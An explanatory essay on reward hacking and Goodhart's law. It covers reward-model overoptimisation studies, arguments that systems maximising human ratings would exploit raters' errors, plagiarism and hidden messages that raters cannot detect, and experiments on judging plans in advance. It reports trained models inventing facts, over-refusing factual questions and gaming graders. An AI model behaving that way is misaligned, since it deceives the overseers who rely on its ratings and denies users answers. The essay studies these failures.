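These are examples of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a written dialogue, includes an everyday example. At 20, Eli Tyre tried to read as many pages a day as he could, and drifted towards lighter books that he could read faster.

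David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in 2018. The "regressional" version is the optimizer's curse with random noise. In the "extremal" version, selection reaches outputs unlike any for which the measure was reliable. For example, longer answers may be better up to a few hundred words and worse after that. The "causal" version involves a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Well-informed writers may write more, but padding an answer doesn't make its writer better informed. In the "adversarial" version, the system deliberately works against the measure. The fooling outputs above are extremal if the system finds them by chance and adversarial if it looks for them.

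### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first carefully measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

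Their formulas for the gold score R use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved from where they started:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, R peaks when d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on pools of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed its predictions on pools of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before R fell.

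Bell-shaped, independent noise can't explain the fall. In the 1,000-story case, expected quality is always half the rating, so it rises whenever the rating does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law. They also note that their experiment measures only the mismatch between a reward model and the source of its labels, not human raters' own errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in training methods that use no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Liu and colleagues explain that a good fit to the original data isn't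 enough because training the system changes which outputs the reward model has to score.

Rubrics don't prevent the effect. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, the training score and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a worse result for a model trained on legal reasoning, whose accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon.

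Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where they trained small language models against two reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling. They attribute the levelling off to the penalty for drifting from the starting version, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their experiments.

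What the systems learned depended on the reward model. One of the two gave higher scores to confident detail, and systems trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, compared with 83–95% before this training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Systems trained on that one left 67% or 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

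Gui and colleagues tested best-of-N selection on 65 combinations of task and reward model, using tasks with checkable answers. Quality rarely fell as N grew, and every clear decline was in code generation. This is reassuring about common faults in reward models, but less so about rare ones, because each prompt had a pool of only 32 answers. If a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000, a pool of 32 contains such an answer only about 3% of the time.

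More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used pools of up to 8,192 answers and found that the best achievable gold score rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only about 40% larger for their largest dataset, with 300,000 comparisons, than for their smallest, with 600. The same pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. A fault shared by all the raters would also be in the gold standard, so this kind of experiment can't show how much damage such a fault does.

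### Yudkowsky's argument about learning from raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made an argument about shared faults in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Tyre and Wentworth quote the relevant item in full. It has roughly four steps:

1. Human raters make systematic errors that are regular enough to describe and predict.
2. The most accurate model of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too. A system that learns the ratings perfectly learns to expect high scores for outputs that cause raters to make mistakes.
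3. A system that maximises the ratings will seek out those outputs.
4. If the system is powerful enough, the result is fatal to the people doing the rating.

The first step is easy to believe. In Wentworth's example, queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it. A park designer who maximised the ratings visitors give afterwards would have little reason to shorten the queues. The second step follows from the first, so most of the dispute is about the last two.

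Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off, in a predictable direction, should be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that small errors are fine if the model is approximately correct everywhere. Specifically, if no rating is off by more than c, the best available output is rated at least its true quality minus c. The highest-rated output has a rating at least that high, and its true quality is at most c below its rating, so it is at most 2c worse than the best output. In the earlier example, c is at least 9 because of the fooling outputs, which makes the guarantee useless. Wentworth thinks human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations, and that a powerful system would reach those situations.

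A commenter on the dialogue objects that selecting hard for high ratings isn't always harmful. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the highest ratings will mostly go to excellent outputs. Gui and colleagues' results support this for some kinds of error. When quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it, stronger selection keeps improving quality if the errors are bell-shaped. If the errors have much heavier tails, the selected output's quality eventually falls back to the average. Another commenter doubts that a rating is always true quality plus some well-behaved error, and suggests that outside familiar cases, ratings and quality might be almost unrelated. Gui and colleagues also show that if errors are largest for bad outputs, selection can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are bell-shaped.

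The third step assumes a system that maximises ratings. Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky's claim is about what would happen if a system did this, and leaves open whether training would produce one. Wentworth thinks it probably would, because whenever ratings and human interests differ during training, a system that pursues ratings gets more reward. Tyre suggests that a system might learn simple rules such as "don't hurt people" early, before it understands how the rating process works, and that these rules might last. He ends up accepting the argument as a good guess about very capable systems, but expects the real ones to be surprising.

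So the argument gives a strong reason not to build a powerful system that maximises human ratings, but it's weaker as a prediction about every system trained on those ratings.

### Turner's argument about optimising a grader

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, took up the case of a system that does have this aim. In 2022 he criticised designs in which one part of an AI system proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. The grader could be a person, a model or a formula. Turner's example is a system meant to produce diamonds, and his reasoning runs as follows:

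1. The system's only aim is to find plans that the grader scores highly.
2. Any grader that people can realistically build will give some plans far higher scores than they deserve.
3. A system that searches a large enough range of plans will find some of these, and they will outscore the honest ones.
4. The system will therefore choose plans that exploit the grader's mistakes, whether or not they produce diamonds.

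Turner doesn't try to prove the second step, which is a judgment about what people can build. If that judgment is right, the problem would affect even a system with a goal as simple as planting flowers, so it doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

Turner distinguishes between using a judgment and optimising it. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using their judgment of fun to help them have a good day. Someone whose only goal is to find the plan, out of all possible plans, that they would judge the most fun is optimising that judgment, and would have a reason to look for ways to trick it.

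He also imagines two children. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but the second child gradually works out what sways his mother's judgment, such as her crush on his gym teacher, and starts spending more time near the teacher. The first child has no reason to do this. The difference between the children grows as they become more capable.

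Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse is usually mild in ordinary life. A researcher who chooses among three projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to pick a disastrous one. The curse becomes serious when a system searches a huge range of plans for the highest score.

One response is to search less hard. In Jessica Taylor's method, quantilisation, a system picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outputs instead of taking the very best. In the earlier example, fooling outputs make up a tenth of the top 1%, so the average quality of the choice is about 1.4, compared with −1.0 for the best-rated of 1,000. This matches the best result from choosing a single winner. Turner asks how anyone would know which starting range of plans to use and where to set the cut-off. The 1% cut-off works in the example only because fooling outputs are much rarer than that. If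 they made up 1% of all outputs, they would fill nearly all of the top 1%.

Another proposal is to give any suspicious plan the lowest possible score. Turner answers that a check able to catch every bad plan would amount to a grader without exploitable mistakes, which the designers lacked in the first place. The Bayesian remedy has a similar weakness because it depends on assumptions about how large the errors are, and a wide search will find cases where those assumptions are wrong.

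Real training also might not produce a system whose only aim is a high score. Turner agrees, and limits his criticism to systems that make decisions with that aim. He doesn't object in principle to using a grader during training to teach a system to care about diamonds themselves. A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue thinks Turner's views make sense for training like ChatGPT's, but that future systems might involve much stronger optimisation than he assumes.

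Some evidence suggests that small models learn habits instead of searching for a grader's mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared 228 pairs of answers with similar gold scores but very different rewards. The higher-reward answers tended to have more formatting, summaries and disclaimers, and none of the answers contained text addressed to the grader. The trained models also became no more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer, and neither reward model scored agreeing higher than disagreeing. These models had fewer than two billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much more capable ones.

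Selecting plans by their ratings can exploit a grader's mistakes even if the system doesn't aim to. If a developer has a system write 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest rating, the developer is doing the search that Turner warns about. If the raters mistakenly give a bad plan the highest rating, the developer will carry it out.

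## Why plagiarism is easier to produce than to detect

The fooling outputs in the last section were invented examples, but a system can produce a real one by plagiarizing. Suppose a developer asks for an original story and the system returns a disguised copy of a prize-winning one. Raters may score it very highly because the prose and plot are excellent and nothing in the text shows its only flaw, which is that somebody else wrote it.

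Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this problem in March 2016 to question whether a smart enough rater can always judge a weaker system. In his example, a system earns reward for writing original critical analyses. A rater can judge from reading an analysis whether it is perceptive and well argued, but to judge whether it is original, the rater also has to know which existing texts the system drew on.

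Taylor and colleagues gave a similar example with novels later that year. They imagined a system that learns to write from a collection of human novels and may be much less intelligent than the person rating it. The system copies one of the novels and applies a simple rewriting scheme, so a text search finds nothing. Anyone comparing the two books would still notice the copying easily, but the rater has only the system's book.

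The argument has four steps:

1. To plagiarise, a system needs only one source that raters will like.
2. To rule out plagiarism, a rater has to compare the work with every text the system might have used.
3. Searching for exact phrases would shorten the job, but paraphrase removes the phrases.
4. A rater can therefore be cleverer than the system, understand the work perfectly, and still not know the one fact that matters.

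The argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim that detection means searching a larger pool of texts. MIRI's version of Taylor's talk says only that this is "often" true. Hidden messages are also hard to detect, since a system could put information into a story that even a rater much cleverer than the system has no practical way to notice.

Even unlimited searching can't always settle whether an output is plagiarised. Suppose two systems produce the same two-line joke, one by copying it and the other by chance. Only the first has plagiarised, but a rater who sees only the text has to give both outputs the same score. In the notation used earlier, the rating B(x, y) depends on the task x and the output y, while plagiarism also depends on how the system arrived at y. Christiano calls the general problem "informed oversight", which refers to this missing information.

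### Why more raters and bigger penalties don't settle it

Suppose the system can copy from ten million texts and each rater knows 1,000 of them. If the system copies a text at random, one rater has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recognising it, and a panel of 100 has about a 1% chance. Even if one rater did recognise it and gave it a very low score, the panel's average would hardly change. The panel would need a rule that lets one rater who can name the source overrule everyone else.

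These odds are too pessimistic for famous books, which many raters would know. Training would therefore discourage copies of *Jane Eyre* more than copies of a forgotten novel from the same decade. If the system sometimes reproduces text from its training data, and raters catch the copies of famous books, copies of obscure books keep their high reward and become more probable, without any planning by the system.

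A developer could try to make up for rare detection with heavy penalties. Suppose honest stories average a rating of 6, copied stories average 9, and a copy that is caught gets −F. With a 10% chance of being caught, copying earns less on average than honest writing only if F is above 21. With a 1% chance, F has to be above 291. But raters may also penalize honest stories by mistake. If they wrongly accuse one in 1,000, a penalty of 291 lowers the average reward for honest writing by about 0.3 points. The wrongly accused stories would be those that happen to resemble something else, so the system would learn to avoid writing them as well.

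### The oracle model

Christiano also described the problem using an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers only one kind of question. One simplified model has a library of ten million texts in no particular order. Anyone can send the oracle a number and get back the text with that number.

The copier sends the oracle one number, receives a good text, rewords it and submits it. The rater can think about the submission for as long as they like and query the same oracle. But the submission doesn't reveal the number, so the rater has to request texts one after another until they find a match. This takes about five million requests on average, compared with the copier's one.

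The natural test is a spot check, in which the rater requests, say, 1,000 texts and compares each with the submission. A copied story passes this test 99.99% of the time and an original story always passes, so passing is almost no evidence that a story is original.

Extra intelligence doesn't help the rater, who already has enough time to think but lacks the source's number, which is about seven digits long. With that number, they could fetch the source in one request and check for plagiarism by reading it. People who expect judging to be easier than doing usually assume that the judge is given a proposed answer and only has to check it. In this model, judging is harder than copying because the judge has to search for the source.

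The model's weak point is its assumption that the library has no order. Real libraries have catalogues and readers remember books, so someone who reads about a captain hunting a white whale thinks of Moby-Dick and doesn't have to search from the first shelf. How well the argument holds in practice therefore depends on how good the available indexes are, and for one kind of copying they are very good.

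### Tracing text back to training data

A language model's training data may contain trillions of words, but a computer can search it quickly once the data has been indexed. One standard method is to list every position in the data and sort the list alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle entry, then repeats the check on that half of the list. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 such steps.

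OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this kind of search for the institute's own language models, whose training data is public. It shows which stretches of a model's answer appear word for word in the training data, along with the documents they come from. Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so only the developers, who run the training, can do the same check on their models.

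A language model could copy fiction verbatim, at least from some books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely. They also found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. The researchers were deliberately trying to extract the text, so their results don't measure how often a model copies when someone simply asks for a story. They do show that a system may not need access to a library to plagiarise, because some of the library's text is already stored in the model.

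Reward models may make this worse. If a system memorised and reproduced a popular Reddit story from Fein and colleagues' training data, their reward model would probably score the copy highly.

An index should catch exact copies with little computation, so the second step of the argument no longer holds for them if the source is in the index. The index would still miss copies of a story that the system found on the web while writing, or of one that exists only in a private archive. Short matches are weak evidence of copying because many stories contain phrases like "she had never seen him before", so a useful check has to look for matches that are long or made of unusual words.

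If a developer uses the index during training to subtract reward for every long match, exact copies become less probable, but copies with a few changes in each sentence keep their reward. Training then favours paraphrase, which the check misses, just as it favoured whatever the graders in the last section missed.

### What paraphrase leaves behind

In an invented example, a copier could turn "The keeper lit the lamp each night for a ship that had sunk thirty years before" into "Every evening, Marta kindled the beacon for a vessel lost three decades ago." The longest run of words the two sentences share is "for a". Anyone who sees both can tell that one comes from the other, but an index of exact phrases can't connect them.

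Searching by meaning works better. A program can convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and then look for the passages whose lists are closest to that of a new passage. This would probably find the keeper's sentence. It would also find many lighthouse stories that weren't plagiarized, and a further check would have to separate those from the plagiarized ones.

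Even a fairly accurate detector makes many false accusations when plagiarism is uncommon. Suppose that 50 stories in 1,000 are disguised copies, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It flags 45 copies and about 48 honest stories, so just over half of its accusations are false. A person could check each flagged story against its supposed source, which takes far less work than searching the library but still requires reading both. The 5 missed copies would keep their high ratings.

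Copied plots are even harder to detect, because a copier can change every sentence, move the story to another century and still keep the sequence of events that made the original good. Research can be copied in the same way, since the valuable part of a paper is often a method that a competent writer could describe in entirely new words. Debora Weber-Wulff, a plagiarism researcher in Berlin, considers plagiarism of ideas almost impossible to prove, even though copied text is often detectable. But research has a searchable literature and experts who know it, so it has provided the best test so far of what raters miss.

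### Experts who looked for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by AI systems. In earlier studies, experts had rated how novel and feasible AI-generated research ideas were, but Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to presume that the documents were plagiarised and to look for the originals. Each expert could choose the three documents out of five closest to their own field, and often spent more than an hour on one.

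The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that its methods matched existing work one-to-one, and a 4 meant that they borrowed significantly from it. When an expert named a source, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors whether they agreed.

Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) got one of the top two scores, and the source authors agreed. Including unconfirmed claims, the figure is 36%. According to the abstract of the published version of *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, experts found partial overlap with earlier work in a further 32% of the ideas and judged only a small fraction completely original. The plagiarised documents didn't credit their sources and had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them.

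Forty of the 50 documents came from one system, which Si and colleagues built for a 2024 study. In that study, human judges rated the system's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The system's instructions prohibited copying the papers it retrieved or building on them.

The contrast between the two studies suggests that a novelty rating partly measures what the rater has read. An expert who doesn't know the source has no reason to mark the idea down, so the system benefits from gaps in the expert's reading. Experts who are told to search for a source can check whether a particular paper exists instead of judging how new the idea feels.

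Reviewers of the paper worried that experts told to presume plagiarism would find it everywhere. Gupta and Pruthi responded with a comparison to software, where people who expect bugs will find more of them and others can then confirm that each bug is real. This is a good defence against the worry that experts would imagine sources. It is weaker on how much overlap counts as plagiarism, because a suspicious reader may set a lower bar than a neutral one. Researchers who wrote the source papers aren't ideal referees either, since some would presumably like to be credited.

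The study also didn't measure the effect of the instruction directly. That would have required two groups of experts to read the same documents, one rating novelty and the other looking for sources. The closest it came was an early step in which the first author examined ten examples that two earlier projects had published to showcase their systems. He found substantial overlap with prior work in six.

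### How much weight the 24% can bear

Those ten examples are among the 50 documents, and the first author is one of the 13 experts. He and Pruthi checked the six cases with the source authors and adjusted the scores to match the replies. If all six were still confirmed after that, they make up half of the confirmed cases, and the rate among the other 40 documents is 15%. The sample is also small, and treating the 50 documents as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 37% for the overall rate.

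A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with human work, which one reviewer said made it impossible to tell whether AI systems plagiarise more than people do. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to find plagiarism concerns in existing peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four machine learning and language conferences held in 2016 and 2017. The share of papers with a serious concern was about 3% overall and ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% by conference.

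This comparison favours the human papers. The conference reviewers were doing ordinary peer review, and Gupta and Pruthi's main point is that experts miss plagiarism when they aren't looking for it. A fair test would ask experts to look for plagiarism in the human papers too. The human rate would probably go up, though these data don't show by how much. Gupta and Pruthi also argue that equal rates would still be a problem, because AI systems make plagiarised papers much easier to produce.

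Some of the examples came from The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to carry out research from idea to finished paper. Its developers replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind that human authors commonly make. The reply has some merit, since researchers often fail to cite relevant work, in many cases because they don't know about it. But it explains a missing reference better than it explains a method that matches an earlier one step by step. The system's own novelty test was also weak. It relied on keyword searches and classed well-known techniques, such as micro-batching (processing training data in small groups), as new.

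### Where automated detectors fail

Gupta and Pruthi also tested detectors on research ideas that a language model had plagiarised on purpose, so they knew the source of each one. A language model given both the copy and the source recognised the plagiarism about 89% of the time. When the detector also had to find the source, the rate fell to 51–69%, depending on the model and the setup. Turnitin, the plagiarism checker that many universities use, caught none of the copies. OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions by searching published papers, also caught none.

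These figures are close to a direct measurement of the asymmetry in Taylor and colleagues' novel example. Copying is fairly easy to see when the two texts are side by side. When the source must first be found, detection falls by 20 to 38 percentage points, even with a search engine for scientific papers and a language model to read the results. Detection was easier in the experiment than it would be in real life, because the source was always a research paper, and research papers are unusually well catalogued. Much published fiction is under copyright and missing from any public search tool.

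Publishers' plagiarism checks can also miss AI-written copies. Slashdot's *Journals Infiltrated With 'Copycat' Papers That Can Be Written By AI* relays a *Nature* report on a September 2025 preprint, in which researchers identified more than 400 copycat papers published in 112 journals over four and a half years. That count excludes copies nobody has found. The researchers also used AI tools to write biomedical studies of this kind and showed that the results could pass publishers' plagiarism checks.

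Search tools will keep improving, and a detector built on a 2026 model would probably beat these scores, but better models will also paraphrase better. It isn't obvious whether detectors or copiers will gain more, and the answer may differ by field. If a complete index of published plots existed, a strong model could compare a new story with its hundred closest matches in a few minutes, and copiers would lose most of their advantage. For now, the lack of such an index seems to be the larger obstacle.

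### Influence, convention and coincidence

Even a perfect search would return resemblances, and someone would have to decide which count as plagiarism. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on how to define and police the plagiarism of ideas now that scientists write with AI. It makes the scientists who use the tools responsible for attribution. That works when a person puts their name to the result, but nobody does during training, so the developer has to define plagiarism in the rating instructions.

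Many resemblances come from convention. A story in which a detective gathers the suspects in the drawing room and names the murderer resembles hundreds of others without plagiarising them. A rater who wants something fresh may reasonably give it a low score for staleness, which needs a different remedy from plagiarism. AI systems seem prone to staleness in research too. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which 936 AI agents each produced a study. Only 20% of the studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. A study that adds nothing new can still be honest about where its ideas came from.

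Influence is hard to separate from copying. Shakespeare took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from a poem that Arthur Brooke published in 1562, and *West Side Story* took it from Shakespeare. A strict rule against borrowed plots would reject both works, but a rule against only copied wording would also allow a system to retell last year's best-selling thriller scene by scene. People usually care whether the later work adds something substantial and whether readers have a fair chance of knowing about the earlier one. The first is a judgment about quality, so raters will disagree about it as much as they do about everything else in a story.

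Style raises a similar question. Some of the models that wrote excerpts for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* were further trained on a particular author's work. A new scene in that author's manner may contain no sentence or event from the books. Many writers would still feel that something of theirs had been taken, and courts and readers may reach different views. A plagiarism detector can't settle the question, because there is no single passage to match.

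Similar works can also arise by coincidence. In March 1951, a British comic and a group of American newspapers each introduced a mischievous boy called Dennis the Menace within days of each other, though the two creators had worked independently. An expert instructed to presume plagiarism would have had a very strong case against whichever came second.

Language models may produce more coincidences of this sort than people do, because their ideas are less varied. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles and abstracts of AI-written papers with those of human papers on the same topics. The AI-written ones were more tightly clustered, with 0.72 to 0.81 times the spread of the human ones, depending on the model. A system that keeps returning to the most obvious ideas will sometimes produce one that somebody has already published. This may look like theft to the person who had the idea first, but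 developers need to distinguish it from copying, because penalising copying won't fix a lack of variety.

In the most awkward case, a writer copies without knowing it. In 1891, when she was eleven, Helen Keller wrote a story called "The Frost King" as a birthday present for the director of a school for the blind. It closely resembled Margaret Canby's "The Frost Fairies". Someone had apparently read Canby's story to Keller a few years earlier, but she had no memory of it. Language models are in a similar position because ordinary text generation leaves no record of which training documents shaped a sentence. Christiano suggested having a system report its sources along with its work, but this would not have revealed Keller's copying, since she believed the story was her own.

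## Rating a plan before anyone carries it out

A plan's quality depends on what happens when somebody carries it out, so a person rating it beforehand lacks facts about the future, rather than a fact about the past such as where a plagiarised story came from.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) takes its definition of a plan from research on automated planning, where a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to one that meets the goal conditions. By that definition, a sequence that doesn't reach the goal isn't a plan, so nobody could recognise a plan just by reading it. For training, a plan is better defined loosely, as a sequence of proposed actions meant to reach a goal. The rater judges it before anyone carries it out, if anyone ever does.

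The true quality of a plan y for task x is then an average over everything that might happen:

U(x, y) = P(o₁ | y) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ | y) × V(o₂) + …

Each o is a possible outcome, P(o | y) is its probability if somebody carries out the plan y, and V(o) is how good it would be. The rater has to think of the outcomes that matter and estimate how likely they are. A rater of stories can skip most of this, because a story matters mostly for its effect on readers, and the rater has just read it.

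Small errors in judging each step also add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working. The plan has about a 35% chance of succeeding, but a rater who gives each step a 95% chance would estimate about 60%.

Taylor and colleagues compare two plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. One is to rent computing power and search efficiently through a wide range of remedies. The other is to spread robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly but do great damage to the biosphere. Either might find a cure, so a rater who asks only whether the plan would reach its goal could give both the same score. The rater also has to foresee the side effects, which may not appear in the plan. For example, a rater might see only good management in a proposal to let the laboratories expand as results come in.

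### Which of two plans helps more

Balepur and colleagues tested people's foresight on tasks where success is easy to measure. They used 300 questions, half mathematics word problems and half trivia questions that require several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question that did not give away the answer. The study collected 5,584 comparisons of plans and 4,388 executions from 126 users. An execution is an attempt to answer a question by following a plan.

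In the main version of the task, users saw both plans for a question and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. They then received one of the two at random and saw its steps one at a time. They had a calculator for mathematics, web search for trivia, and 180 seconds to find the answer. People who followed a plan they were given tended to be faster and more accurate than people who wrote their own.

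Working out which plan helped more took some statistics. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after the first. A plan might therefore look good only because more skilful users happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. In simplified form, the chance that user j answers item i correctly on the first try is

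P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

where θ is the user's skill, β is the item's difficulty and γ is how sharply the item separates skilled users from less skilled ones. The formula is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the gap between skill and difficulty instead of the gap between two scores.

A similar equation models the time users took to answer correctly, which rises with difficulty and falls with skill. Both equations use the same underlying difficulty, so each item gets a single score that reflects accuracy and speed. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty is more helpful, because the question is the same and the difference must come from the plans.

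Choosing at random would identify the more helpful plan in half of the pairs. The table gives the success rates of several predictors.

| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Which plan worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

The agent in the last row followed the plans itself, with similar tools. The reward models correctly predicted which plan would help it in only 35% to 43% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

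### When people preferred the less helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Some of the preferred plans had flaws that appeared only when users carried them out. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Users preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

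In other cases the wording seems to have misled people. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, perhaps because it sounded more engaging. When they searched for that phrase, five of them ended up on a page about *John Carter*, which was a flop.

People also favoured familiar methods. In one problem, users had to find how many three-pointers a basketball player averages per game, given that she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-pointers per game. Most users preferred a plan that works with totals for all 15 games and divides at the end, but only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right first time. The other plan starts by working out the points per game, and everyone who followed it got the answer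 right.

A valid plan can still fail if it is carried out badly. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent on the least helpful plans. In most of them, the steps were sound but the user or agent carried one out incorrectly. One user had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six letters instead of seven. To catch such mistakes, a rater would have to predict where people are likely to make them, as well as check that every step is correct.

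### How much of this could be noise?

Users carried out the 600 plans 4,388 times, or about seven times per plan, so each plan's measured helpfulness depends a lot on luck. (The paper's appendix lists slightly higher averages of 8.99 for mathematics and 7.86 for trivia.) Balepur and colleagues report that five runs of their statistical model all gave the same result for which plan in each pair was more helpful. But all five runs used the same data, so this doesn't show that a new group of users would produce the same rankings.

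If users answer correctly 85% of the time, which is close to the rate in the study, the standard error of one plan's measured accuracy is roughly √(0.85 × 0.15 / 7.3), or about 13 percentage points. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two plans is about 19 points.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much the plans really differ. If the true differences and the errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, the measurement ranks a pair correctly with probability

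q = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation between true and measured differences. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is about 0.47 and q is about 66%. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, q is about 76%.

Even a rater with perfect foresight would therefore have agreed with the measurements only 66% or 76% of the time. The users' results are well below both figures, so noise alone can't explain them. It could still have hidden some skill. If users pick the truly better plan with probability a, and their mistakes are independent of the measurement's, they will agree with the measurement in aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) of the pairs. Solving for a gives these estimates:

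| | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Estimated foresight if true differences are large (20 points) | 54% | 61% |
| Estimated foresight if true differences are small (10 points) | 56% | 68% |

These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because pairs that are too close to measure reliably are likely to be hard for users to judge too. They are also imprecise, since with 150 pairs in each subject, the observed percentages have a margin of error of about 8 points before any correction.

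Another comparison in the paper avoids most of this noise by pooling executions instead of ranking individual plans. Users received plans at random, so Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they preferred with people who got the other one. Accuracy and speed rarely differed. If each subject had about 600 executions on each side, the margin of error for accuracy would be about 4 points. True differences with a standard deviation of 10 points have an average size of 8, so a difference would probably have been detectable if users had always preferred the better plan. If they had preferred it six times out of ten, the difference would have been only about 2 points, which could easily have gone unnoticed.

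The result also depends on what counts as helpful. Users had preferred the higher-ranked plan in 61.3% of pairs when Balepur and colleagues ranked mathematics plans by speed alone, but in 49.7% when they ranked them by accuracy alone. Users seem to have had some idea which plan would be quicker but little idea which would lead to the right answer.

So the study gives good evidence that people were poor at predicting which plan would work better, but not that they couldn't predict it at all. The noise also makes the 129 cases harder to interpret. Under the assumptions above, in about 30% to 46% of them the users would have chosen the better plan and the measurement would be wrong. In the Andrew Stanton example, the two plans were 67% and 100% accurate, a difference of two or three wrong answers with seven executions each.

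### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Those tasks took people less than three minutes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied plans that took weeks to carry out. They recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one natural language processing idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had already rated all 43 ideas as proposals in the 2024 study whose idea-writing system Gupta and Pruthi later checked for plagiarism.

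Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. They had three months, and could change details such as the datasets but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

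| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

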